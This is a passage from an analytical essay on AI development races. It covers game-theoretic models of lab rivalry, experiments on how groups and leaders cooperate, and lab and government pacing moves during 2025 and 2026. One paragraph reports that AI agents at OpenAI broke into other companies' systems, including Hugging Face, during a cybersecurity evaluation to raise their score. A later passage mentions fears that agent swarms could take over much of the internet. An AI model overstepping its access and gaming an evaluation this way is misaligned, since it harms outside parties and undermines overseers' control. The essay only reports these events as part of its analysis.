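The last few paragraphs assumed that a safe outcome is equally good for the world whoever brings it about. People who build powerful AI may not believe that. They may expect that a rival would use it to entrench a dictatorship, or would neglect what they think matters most.

Let d be the share of the world's value that a team thinks would be lost if a rival succeeded safely instead. If d = 0, the team thinks that it makes no difference to the world who wins. If d = 1, it thinks that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A value of 0.2 could mean that the team expects the rival to do a slightly worse job, or that it sees a one in five chance of something as bad as extinction. A rival's safe success is now worth 1 − e + w(1 − d), and enmity becomes

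(e + dw)/(1 + w).

The next table shows the chance of disaster when e = 1, first for two teams and then for five.

| Weight on the world (w) | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 80% | 50%, 80% | 50%, 80% | 50%, 80% |
| 1 | 0%, 60% | 20%, 68% | 33%, 73% | 50%, 80% |
| 4 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 50% | 17%, 67% | 50%, 80% |

In the last column, where w = 1 and d = 1, enmity is back to 1. However much it cares about the world, a team that is sure its rival's victory would be a catastrophe behaves exactly like one that cares only about profit.

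As w grows, enmity approaches d, the teams' moral disagreement. Perfect altruists, who have no personal interest in winning, therefore race if d is large enough. Two such teams take every precaution only if d is at most one half, and five only if it is at most one fifth. If each of five selfless teams believed that a rival's success would make the world 30 percent less valuable, they would run a 33 percent risk of losing all of the world's value.

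Greater concern for the world can even make a race more dangerous. Suppose the members of two teams have little personal stake in winning (e = 0.2), but each team thinks the other would use AI very badly (d = 0.8). If they care only about their own careers, they take every precaution. If they put four times as much weight on the fate of the world as on their careers, enmity rises to 0.68 and the chance of disaster rises to 26 percent.

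Some of this disagreement is about facts. If each of two labs believes the other would hand its AI to a dictator, evidence could change their minds. Disagreement about values is harder to resolve, because each side may correctly predict what the other would do and still dislike it.

Very strong disapproval does not imply a high d, however. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that in 1942 some physicists feared an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He despised the Nazis but still ranked their victory far above extinction.

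The project still went ahead. Compton was willing to proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was no more than about three in a million, and the physicists calculated that it was slightly lower. If the bomb raised the chance of victory by 10 percentage points, accepting a risk at Compton's limit would imply an enmity of about 0.00003. But Polborn calls it a fantasy to think anyone could bound the risk so precisely, and suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate. Accepting that risk for the same 10 points would imply an enmity of about 0.09, roughly 3,000 times as high.

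### The saviour's trap

Rivals can also distrust each other's competence. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the result the "savior's trap". Two players can each deploy AGI, and a player that waits expects the other to deploy instead. Deploying costs I, and success is worth V to the player that deploys. If deployment fails, both players lose D. If both have the same chance π of deploying safely, the expected loss from a failure does not affect the decision, as explained earlier. In a winner-take-all race, each player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π.

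If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 90 percent, a player will deploy once AGI is worth more than about 11, but after counting the risk of failure, it expects to lose by deploying unless AGI is worth more than about 122. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Kindness towards the rival does not shrink this range, because a player that gives its rival's payoff a weight a below 1 still prefers to go first whenever that gives it a higher payoff than going second. Going second instead would only swap the two players' payoffs.

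If each player thinks it is the safer of the two, going first has an extra benefit. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it equals D multiplied by the difference in safety. In the example, a player that thinks it is one percentage point safer than its rival gains a premium of 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AGI that was worth almost nothing. The more a player fears disaster, the larger the premium and the sooner it deploys. Kindness multiplies the premium by 1 + a, because the player also wants to save the rival from the rival's own mistakes.

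At most one of the two can be right about being safer. Tan suggests that the heads of several major labs reason this way, but the paper doesn't cite sources for their statements.

The same suspicion also increases the risk in Armstrong's model. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 0.5, who would normally take every precaution, each believe that the other's precautions are 10 percentage points less effective than their own. Both then have more reason to win, and in equilibrium each lowers its safety level to 90 percent. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 percent, even though the safety gap they suspected doesn't exist. Tan's result is more extreme because Tan assumes that waiting achieves nothing.

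### When a small edge decides the race

Players in Polborn's model may run a large risk even though restraint reduces the danger and they fear disaster far more than they want to win. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. The loosest restrictions determine the chance of a catastrophe, which lowers every player's payoff by 1. If there is no catastrophe, looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning a prize.

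Suppose two players compete for a prize worth a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. This corresponds to w = 10 in the earlier calculation and an enmity of about 0.09, so in Armstrong's model with μ = 1 they would take every precaution. In Polborn's model, the result depends on how much a small advantage improves a player's chance of winning. If restrictions that are 10 percent looser raise that chance from 50 to 57 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is 6.7 percent, compared with 42 percent if they raise it to 95 percent.

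Armstrong's formula gives a similar answer if skill matters much less. With the same enmity and μ = 0.1, two teams face a 45 percent chance of disaster. The wish to survive can therefore replace altruism only if cutting safety brings no more than a modest advantage. If cutting safety nearly guarantees victory, even players who value their lives ten times as much as the prize will risk dying to win it.

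In Polborn's model, unlike in Tan's, concern for other people would reduce the risk. If the players cared enough about the public to count a catastrophe as ten times worse than their own deaths, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 42 percent to about 7 percent. But all of them would have to care that much, because every player chooses the same restrictions, and the player who values winning most determines how loose they are. Once one player has exposed everyone to a danger, the others gain no safety by holding back and only reduce their own chance of winning. In the case with the less decisive advantage, replacing one of the two players with someone who values the prize at half the loss raises the chance of catastrophe from 6.7 to 23 percent.

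Polborn's model and that of Armstrong and colleagues differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. With five players instead of two, Polborn's 42 percent falls to 32 percent, while in Armstrong's model with unknown capabilities, adding teams never reduces the danger. In Armstrong's model only the winner's AI ever runs, so a team with many rivals seldom suffers from its own shortcuts. In Polborn's, a shortcut can kill the player who takes it whether or not that player would have won, and it is less likely to decide the race when there are more players. Which model is more realistic depends on whether an AI can cause a catastrophe before anyone has won.

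## Do groups and leaders behave like individuals?

In the calculations above, an entire lab had the same preferences as one Swiss student. Real labs and governments decide through boards, committees and cabinets, and the people in charge usually had to compete for their positions. Groups tend to be more competitive than individuals in a prisoner's dilemma, but the few experiments on executives and policymakers do not show that these leaders are more selfish than students.

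### Groups in the prisoner's dilemma

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups, mostly in prisoner's dilemmas, and found that groups generally competed more. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect.

A later replication gives an idea of its size. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025), 398 students at the University of Southampton played once, either as individuals or as group members. The payoffs in the basic version were as follows.

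| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| Compete | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

In one version of the game, individuals competed 43 percent of the time and group members 69 percent. In the four other versions, one side had more power over the payoffs. Across all five versions, individuals competed 63 percent of the time and group members 74 percent.

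Wildschut and Insko told each student that she belonged to a group of about ten whose majority vote would decide, but she never talked to the others and answered alone. In the 2003 review, the gap between groups and individuals was larger when members made a joint decision than when each decided separately, so a real committee might show a larger gap than these students did.

### Fear and greed

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is fear, because people trust a group less than they trust a person and so compete to protect themselves. The other is greed, because being in a group makes it easier to exploit a cooperative opponent. Members can encourage each other, hide behind a collective decision, feel obliged to favor their own side, or tell themselves they are doing it for their teammates.

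If AI labs race out of fear, they are in a stag hunt and would slow down if they could verify that their rivals had done so too. A lab driven by greed is in a prisoner's dilemma and would use that same information to pull ahead.

*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes earlier experiments designed to separate fear from greed by varying the size of each side. Fear should grow with the size of the opposing side, and greed with the size of one's own. People defected most when three faced three and least when one faced one. When one faced three, both the lone person and the group defected at rates in between, which suggests that both motives matter.

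The Southampton results point more towards greed. In the basic version, group members did not expect worse behavior from their opponents than individuals did, yet they competed much more. The students also rated the reasons for their choices from 1 to 7. Averaged over all versions, group members rated the wish to earn more than the other side about 0.9 points higher than individuals did, and distrust about 0.4 points higher. But the students gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

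Loyalty to teammates can have the same effect as greed. Suppose a student casts the deciding vote in a group of ten. If her group competes, she and her nine teammates gain 20 points each, while ten outsiders lose 40 each. If she gives everyone else's points the same weight, she will cooperate as long as that weight is above 9 percent of the weight she gives her own. Playing alone, she would need a weight of 50 percent, so someone who cares about all others equally should be more willing to cooperate in a group. But if she cares less than 45 percent as much about outsiders as about her teammates, the teammates' gain always matters more to her than the outsiders' loss, and greater concern for people in general only makes her more inclined to compete.

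Favoritism towards compatriots in Romano's experiment was far milder than that, but an executive's sense of duty to staff and shareholders might not be. Executives also have to answer to shareholders, and ministers to voters. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports that the gap between how individuals and groups behave grows when people have to answer for their choices, because they feel more pressure to favor their own side.

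In the 2003 review, the gap between groups and individuals was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent always cooperated or chose freely. Groups seem to exploit opponents who let them, and to restrain themselves more when opponents retaliate. This favors race models in which labs can react to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's. But the gap was larger when the two sides could talk freely and when their interests conflicted sharply. Talking therefore seems to help individuals more than groups, perhaps because groups find each other's promises less believable.

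Unequal power made both individuals and groups more competitive. The stronger side in an unequal game competed 80 percent of the time and the weaker side 65 percent, compared with 57 percent for equally matched sides. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader has enough of a lead to be careful, and the danger comes from the laggard. The students' behavior gives some reason to worry about the leader too, although having more influence over the payoffs is not the same as being ahead in a race.

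### Are groups greedier or just better at games?

Economists tend to describe the same behavior more favorably. Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* that groups follow the standard predictions of game theory more closely than individuals, who are more subject to biases and cognitive limits. In ultimatum and dictator games, groups usually keep a larger share than individuals do. But Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui found in 1997 that when two people had to divide money as a team, the more generous person tended to prevail.

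If groups are simply better at pursuing their own interests, they should compete more in a prisoner's dilemma and less wherever competing is a mistake. Some evidence supports this. In a lottery contest, where individuals spend far more than they should, Roman Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang (2010) found that pairs who decided together spent about 25 percent less than individuals. Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter (2010) found that teams reached better outcomes than individuals in coordination games, including weakest-link games. So a lab run by a committee may be more dangerous than one run by a lone founder if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and safer if it is a stag hunt.

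Sheremeta and Zhang's pairs had to agree on a single bid, but Klaus Abbink and his coauthors (2010) let each team member choose how much to contribute to the team's effort in a contest. These teams spent even more than individuals, and they spent more still when teammates could punish each other for contributing too little. Peer punishment, which sustains cooperation within a group, can therefore intensify a contest between groups. AI labs involve both kinds of decision, since a board sets the budget and hundreds of researchers each decide how hard to work.

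Deliberation does not correct the biases that matter most in foreign policy, either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his coauthors experimentally tested three tendencies that make conflict more likely: discounting a proposal because a rival made it, assuming that harm was intentional, and gambling to avoid a loss. Groups were just as prone to them as individuals, with or without a leader, and diverse groups did no better than like-minded ones.

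*Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Kertzer, Carly Wayne and others, found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. Resolve is willingness to stand firm, so the study didn't directly test whether a group would believe a rival's offer to slow down. But a board that has decided its competitor will never stop may be hard to persuade otherwise, even if the competitor makes a sacrifice to show that it would.

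### Chief executives in a trust game

If the people who reach the top are unusually selfish, experiments on students will make AI labs look less selfish than they are. Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, tested this with 126 students and 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, most of whom they recruited at the industry's annual conference. Participants played in anonymous pairs, and each player started with 10 units of money. The first player could send any amount to the second, who received three times that amount and then decided how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player who expected this would send nothing.

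| | Students | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Average share of the tripled amount returned | 32% | 44% |
| First player's average earnings | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| Second player's average earnings | 17.5 | 20.1 |

The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students. Fehr and List then let the first player threaten to fine the second 4 units for returning less than the first had asked for. About 79 percent of the students made the threat, but only 61 percent of the executives did. The threat backfired, as executives who faced it returned 33 percent, while those whose partners could have threatened them but chose not to returned 61 percent. When no threat was possible, executives returned 44 percent, so partners seem to have earned goodwill by choosing not to threaten.

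This is good evidence that running a company does not require a selfish character, but it does not show that executives are kinder than other people. The executives were older, richer and more often male than the students, and Fehr and List did not collect the data needed to adjust for this. Each unit was worth $2 to an executive and 20 cents to a student, which was meant to offset the difference in their incomes. The executives also knew that their partners came from the same small industry. Perhaps most importantly, nobody could gain anything by beating the other player, so a mill owner who would return a stranger's money in the game might still undercut him for a contract.

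### Policymakers who reject low offers

In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) had 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years of experience, play the ultimatum game. The participants included former members of Congress, senior officials and corporate strategists, according to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*. Each played once as proposer and once as responder. They made higher offers than students and members of the public, and were more likely to reject low ones. The most experienced were the most likely to reject low offers.

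David Victor, one of the researchers, told the university that the result suggests global problems may be easier to solve than many experts think. That seems too hopeful, because being willing to reject low offers helps secure a fair deal when the proposer expects it, but otherwise can lead to a rejected offer in which both sides lose the gains from a deal. The participants also knew they were facing other experienced policymakers, so they may have demanded more because of their opponents rather than their own character.

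In a race, the same trait could be harmful. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, a person who would accept no less than 30 percent of the money has an envy parameter of 0.75, and one who would accept no less than 40 percent has an envy parameter of 2. With these values and average guilt, the race model gives a 76 percent chance of disaster for two teams of the first kind and 87 percent for two of the second. This calculation takes envy too literally, because losing a fair race is not insulting in the way a mean offer is. But it shows why a leader who insists on fair bargains would not necessarily compete more safely.

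### How different are leaders from the public?

Both of those studies used small, unusual samples. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. Each experiment changed something about a situation and measured how that affected people's decisions. Out of 162 such changes, only 19 (12 percent) had significantly different effects on elites and the public after a correction for multiple tests.

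Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed that result but questioned how much it means. They judged 139 of the changes to be proper tests, and only 28 of these had a significant effect on the public. If a change affects nobody, elites and the public will look alike. Elites responded differently from the public in 12 of those 28 tests, or 43 percent.

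That figure may be too high, because picking out the changes that had a significant effect on the public tends to select those whose effect the experiment overestimated, which makes the elites' response look different by comparison. Guntermann and Lenz consider 28 cases too few for strong conclusions. They also compared the decisions people made when the experimenters changed nothing, and found a correlation of 0.87 between elites and the public. But a correlation measures whether the same questions get high or low answers from both groups, so it could be perfect even if elites were 10 points more willing to use force on every question.

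Differences among leaders may matter more than the average gap between leaders and everyone else. In *Homo Diplomaticus* (2017), Rathbun, Kertzer and Paradis combined a bargaining experiment with archival research on German foreign policy in the 1920s. They argue that the calculating, self-interested player of game theory is a particular kind of person, who cares mainly about her own gains and enjoys thinking hard. In the experiment, people with both traits made the most strategic offers. Selfish people who disliked hard thinking adapted less well to how much power they had.

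A strategic egoist may not be the most dangerous person to run a lab. When Germany was weak in the 1920s, its foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, pursued national interests through agreements with France and Britain that many German nationalists rejected. A similarly calculating lab director would race in a prisoner's dilemma but would recognize a stag hunt and look for a deal. In related experiments, reported in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many member countries.

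### Does competition remove cautious leaders?

Leaders' preferences might hardly matter if competition leaves only those who race. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition selects firms that make profits, whether or not anyone in them is trying to maximize profits. Applied to AI, the argument is that a cautious lab loses investors to faster rivals and its best researchers to labs with better models, while a government that slows down loses the next election to opponents who promise to win the race. The population of developers in the model by Han and colleagues changes through this kind of selection.

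Investors can punish caution. Tony Dye, a British fund manager, refused to buy technology shares in the late 1990s because he thought they were overpriced. His firm lost clients, who judged him on his results at the time, and he left in early 2000, shortly before those shares collapsed.

Selection is especially bad at weeding out labs that risk rare disasters. If a shortcut carries a 2 percent chance of ruin each year, about 90 percent of the labs that take it will survive five years, and most of those will look better managed than their careful rivals. If one lab's disaster would ruin everyone, the market can't reward the careful labs afterward.

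But selection also takes time. Suppose a careful lab's revenue grows by 40 percent a year and a reckless one's by 60 percent. If they start level, the reckless lab has 60 percent of their combined revenue after three years and 66 percent after five. By then the careful lab is well behind, but its revenue has still grown more than fivefold. In a race that lasts a few years, slower growth alone would not remove it. Investors who expect it to fall behind could remove it much sooner by refusing to fund it, so the argument depends less on market competition than on what a small number of investors believe.

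There is some experimental evidence about voting. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play the collective-risk game for them, and let them vote the representatives out after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed too little and left others to make up the difference. Fairer representatives made up nearly all of it, so the result was not a disaster. But if the AI race is a weakest-link game, other players cannot make up for one who contributes too little.

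Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with American local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Politicians in highly competitive districts were among the most willing. This fits the selection argument, but close elections might instead change how politicians behave once they are in office. Entrenching a party is also a different choice from racing to build AI.

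Leaders may also misjudge what voters want. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If leaders make the same mistake about AI, they might reject an agreement that their voters would have accepted.

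### Leaders with room to choose

Competition constrains some leaders much less than others. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. He used that freedom to spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite their complaints. This kind of control lets founders pursue their own goals, which may or may not include caution.

Some AI companies have tried to protect caution by adopting a legal mission. Anthropic created a trust that can choose a majority of the company's directors and whose members own no shares in it. OpenAI placed its business under a nonprofit board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The dispute was about more than safety, but it showed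 that a board's legal authority has little effect if the people and the computing power can go elsewhere.

Staff can also push companies toward restraint. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. Skilled researchers are scarce, so labs have to take their views seriously, but researchers can favor speed as easily as restraint.

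*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), by Tyler Jost, Kertzer and others, suggests that leaders' decisions depend partly on who is in the room, which would not be the case if competition left them no choice. The researchers studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated how hawkish each participant was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the presidents' own views. Presidents may have invited hawks when they were already leaning towards force, so the advisers did not necessarily cause the choice. But these decisions took place during an intense superpower rivalry, when the selection argument should be strongest.

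### Which findings carry over

The earlier experiments therefore apply to labs and states to very different degrees.

| Finding in individuals | When groups decide | When experienced leaders decide |
|---|---|---|
| Many people give up money to help a stranger | Weaker, especially when interests conflict sharply | Holds among coffee executives, in a game with nothing to win |
| People respond in kind to what others do | Probably holds, since groups compete less against opponents who reciprocate | Holds for repaying trust |
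| People pay a cost to reject unfair treatment | Probably weaker, if groups pursue their own interests more closely | Holds, and may be stronger |
| People overspend in contests | Weaker if the group agrees on one bid, stronger if each member chooses | Little or no evidence |
| People often fail to coordinate on the best outcome | Weaker, because teams coordinate better | Little or no evidence |
| Cooperation collapses when nobody knows where the danger begins | Little or no evidence | Little or no evidence |

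The gap in the last row matters most because that situation most resembles AI development. Groups' skill at coordination might not help there, since an uncertain threshold can turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, where groups do worse than individuals. An experiment could test this by having committees of real executives compete for a prize while sharing the risk of losing everything.

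## How have AI labs and governments responded to each other?

Nobody has run that experiment, but labs and governments publicly made choices like the ones it would test throughout 2025 and 2026. Conditional cooperators hold back when their rivals do, so the order in which labs slowed down is some evidence of whether they cooperate conditionally. The evidence is weak because there were few such decisions and most had several possible causes. Rivals can also match a statement far more easily than a sacrifice, so it matters what each side gave up and whether outsiders could check it.

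### Promises with an escape clause

The major labs publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies on the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take. Several of these frameworks make a lab's precautions depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says some precautions benefit society much less unless the whole field takes them, and that DeepMind's adoption of them may depend on whether others follow.

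Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were moving ahead quickly. According to *Time*, Anthropic promised in the new policy to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and the latest version listed in Anthropic (2026) took effect on July 8.

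These clauses resemble the tables in which the students in Fischbacher's experiment wrote down how much they would give for each amount the others gave. But apart from Anthropic's promise to match competitors, they mostly allow a lab to do less under certain conditions. Each lab also decides for itself whether a rival has been reckless, and could be wrong. Under the promise to delay when in the lead, two labs that each believe the other is ahead can both carry on.

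Labs did cooperate on smaller things. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. This didn't require either lab to go first or slow down.

### The call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted the other leading labs to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this kind of proposal as conditional and collective, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

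During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a higher score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that labs might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

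In the same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. By September the statement had 1,386 signatures, including one from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who commented that the plan would work only if it was international.

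Signing required very little and committed nobody to anything. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That objection is fair if the labs are in a stag hunt and have done nothing to find out whether their rivals would stop too, but it is weaker if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where stopping alone only lets a rival win the race.

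John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing, which was to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt, a player needs to know that the others want the stag and that they know she wants it too. A non-binding statement can help with that, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

By early September Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

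### One promise and two conditions

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs had to improve their models more slowly because AI had started to speed up the building of better AI. He also feared that a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps.

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this whatever the others did.
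2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some of this would need the government's help for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Only the first step was unilateral. It doesn't slow anything down by itself, but it lets others check whether a lab is keeping a promise to go slower. This order makes sense for a lab that wants to cooperate but is afraid of being exploited, because it can prove how it is behaving before giving up any speed.

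*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the lab xAI, had all agreed in public. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

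OpenAI did make one visible sacrifice by putting off selling shares to the public, which Altman said would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not leave it short of money to race with. Anthropic still went public in November.

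### A lawsuit and an accord

Six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

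The claim is awkward for the labs because the same behavior can be good or bad for the public. Antitrust law exists to stop firms from agreeing to hold back a product, since customers usually end up paying more for less. But holding back may be what the public needs when the product endangers people who never bought it. Whatever its merits, the suit makes it more expensive for labs to cooperate. It affects a careful lab somewhat as students in some of Herrmann's cities affected generous contributors by punishing them, although the subscribers may simply want better chatbots.

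The US government could have decided who had to slow down, and it had already shown that it could stop a lab. Parekh writes that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In August it agreed with the leading companies on a voluntary review of new models for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not plan to publish the rules and had apparently left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the review is secret, rivals can't easily learn whether a competitor has been careful.

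On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- a separate internal team that checks those controls
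- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on the pace of development. In the earlier models, it would count as cheap talk about pace, but the inspections it promises could later make such talk believable.

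Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Even Huang signed, which suggests that the accord required little of a company that opposed slowing down. On the same day, Basu reports, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth layers are meant to catch that kind of failure, but no one outside a company can force it to set them up.

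### Letting outsiders in

Access for independent evaluators is the clearest case of one lab following another. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

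On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic was two weeks away from selling shares and would probably not have chosen to publish that criticism.

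Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Competition makes verification necessary, but it also limits what a lab will reveal. An evaluator who sees everything but may publish only part of it can still confirm that a lab kept its word without giving away how its models work. That may be enough if rivals trust the evaluator.

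The two labs' agreements also differ in what outsiders may say and when they may say it. A right to request delays could matter a lot if a rival's next move takes only weeks.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can impose serious penalties. METR can report publicly that a lab has broken a promise, but it can't make the lab stop.

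### Six weeks in November

By November 30 Anthropic had slowed its AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed the voluntary steps the company was already taking. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models.

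Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead, and it is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

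The world gains much less time from the six-week delay than Anthropic may lose. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic might do with the time, such as protecting its AI model from thieves, which was one of the delay's main purposes.

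Amodei announced a second restraint as an experiment. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows two estimates of what such waits would achieve.

| Waiting period | AI Futures Project: full automation of AI research | AI Futures Project: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
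|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

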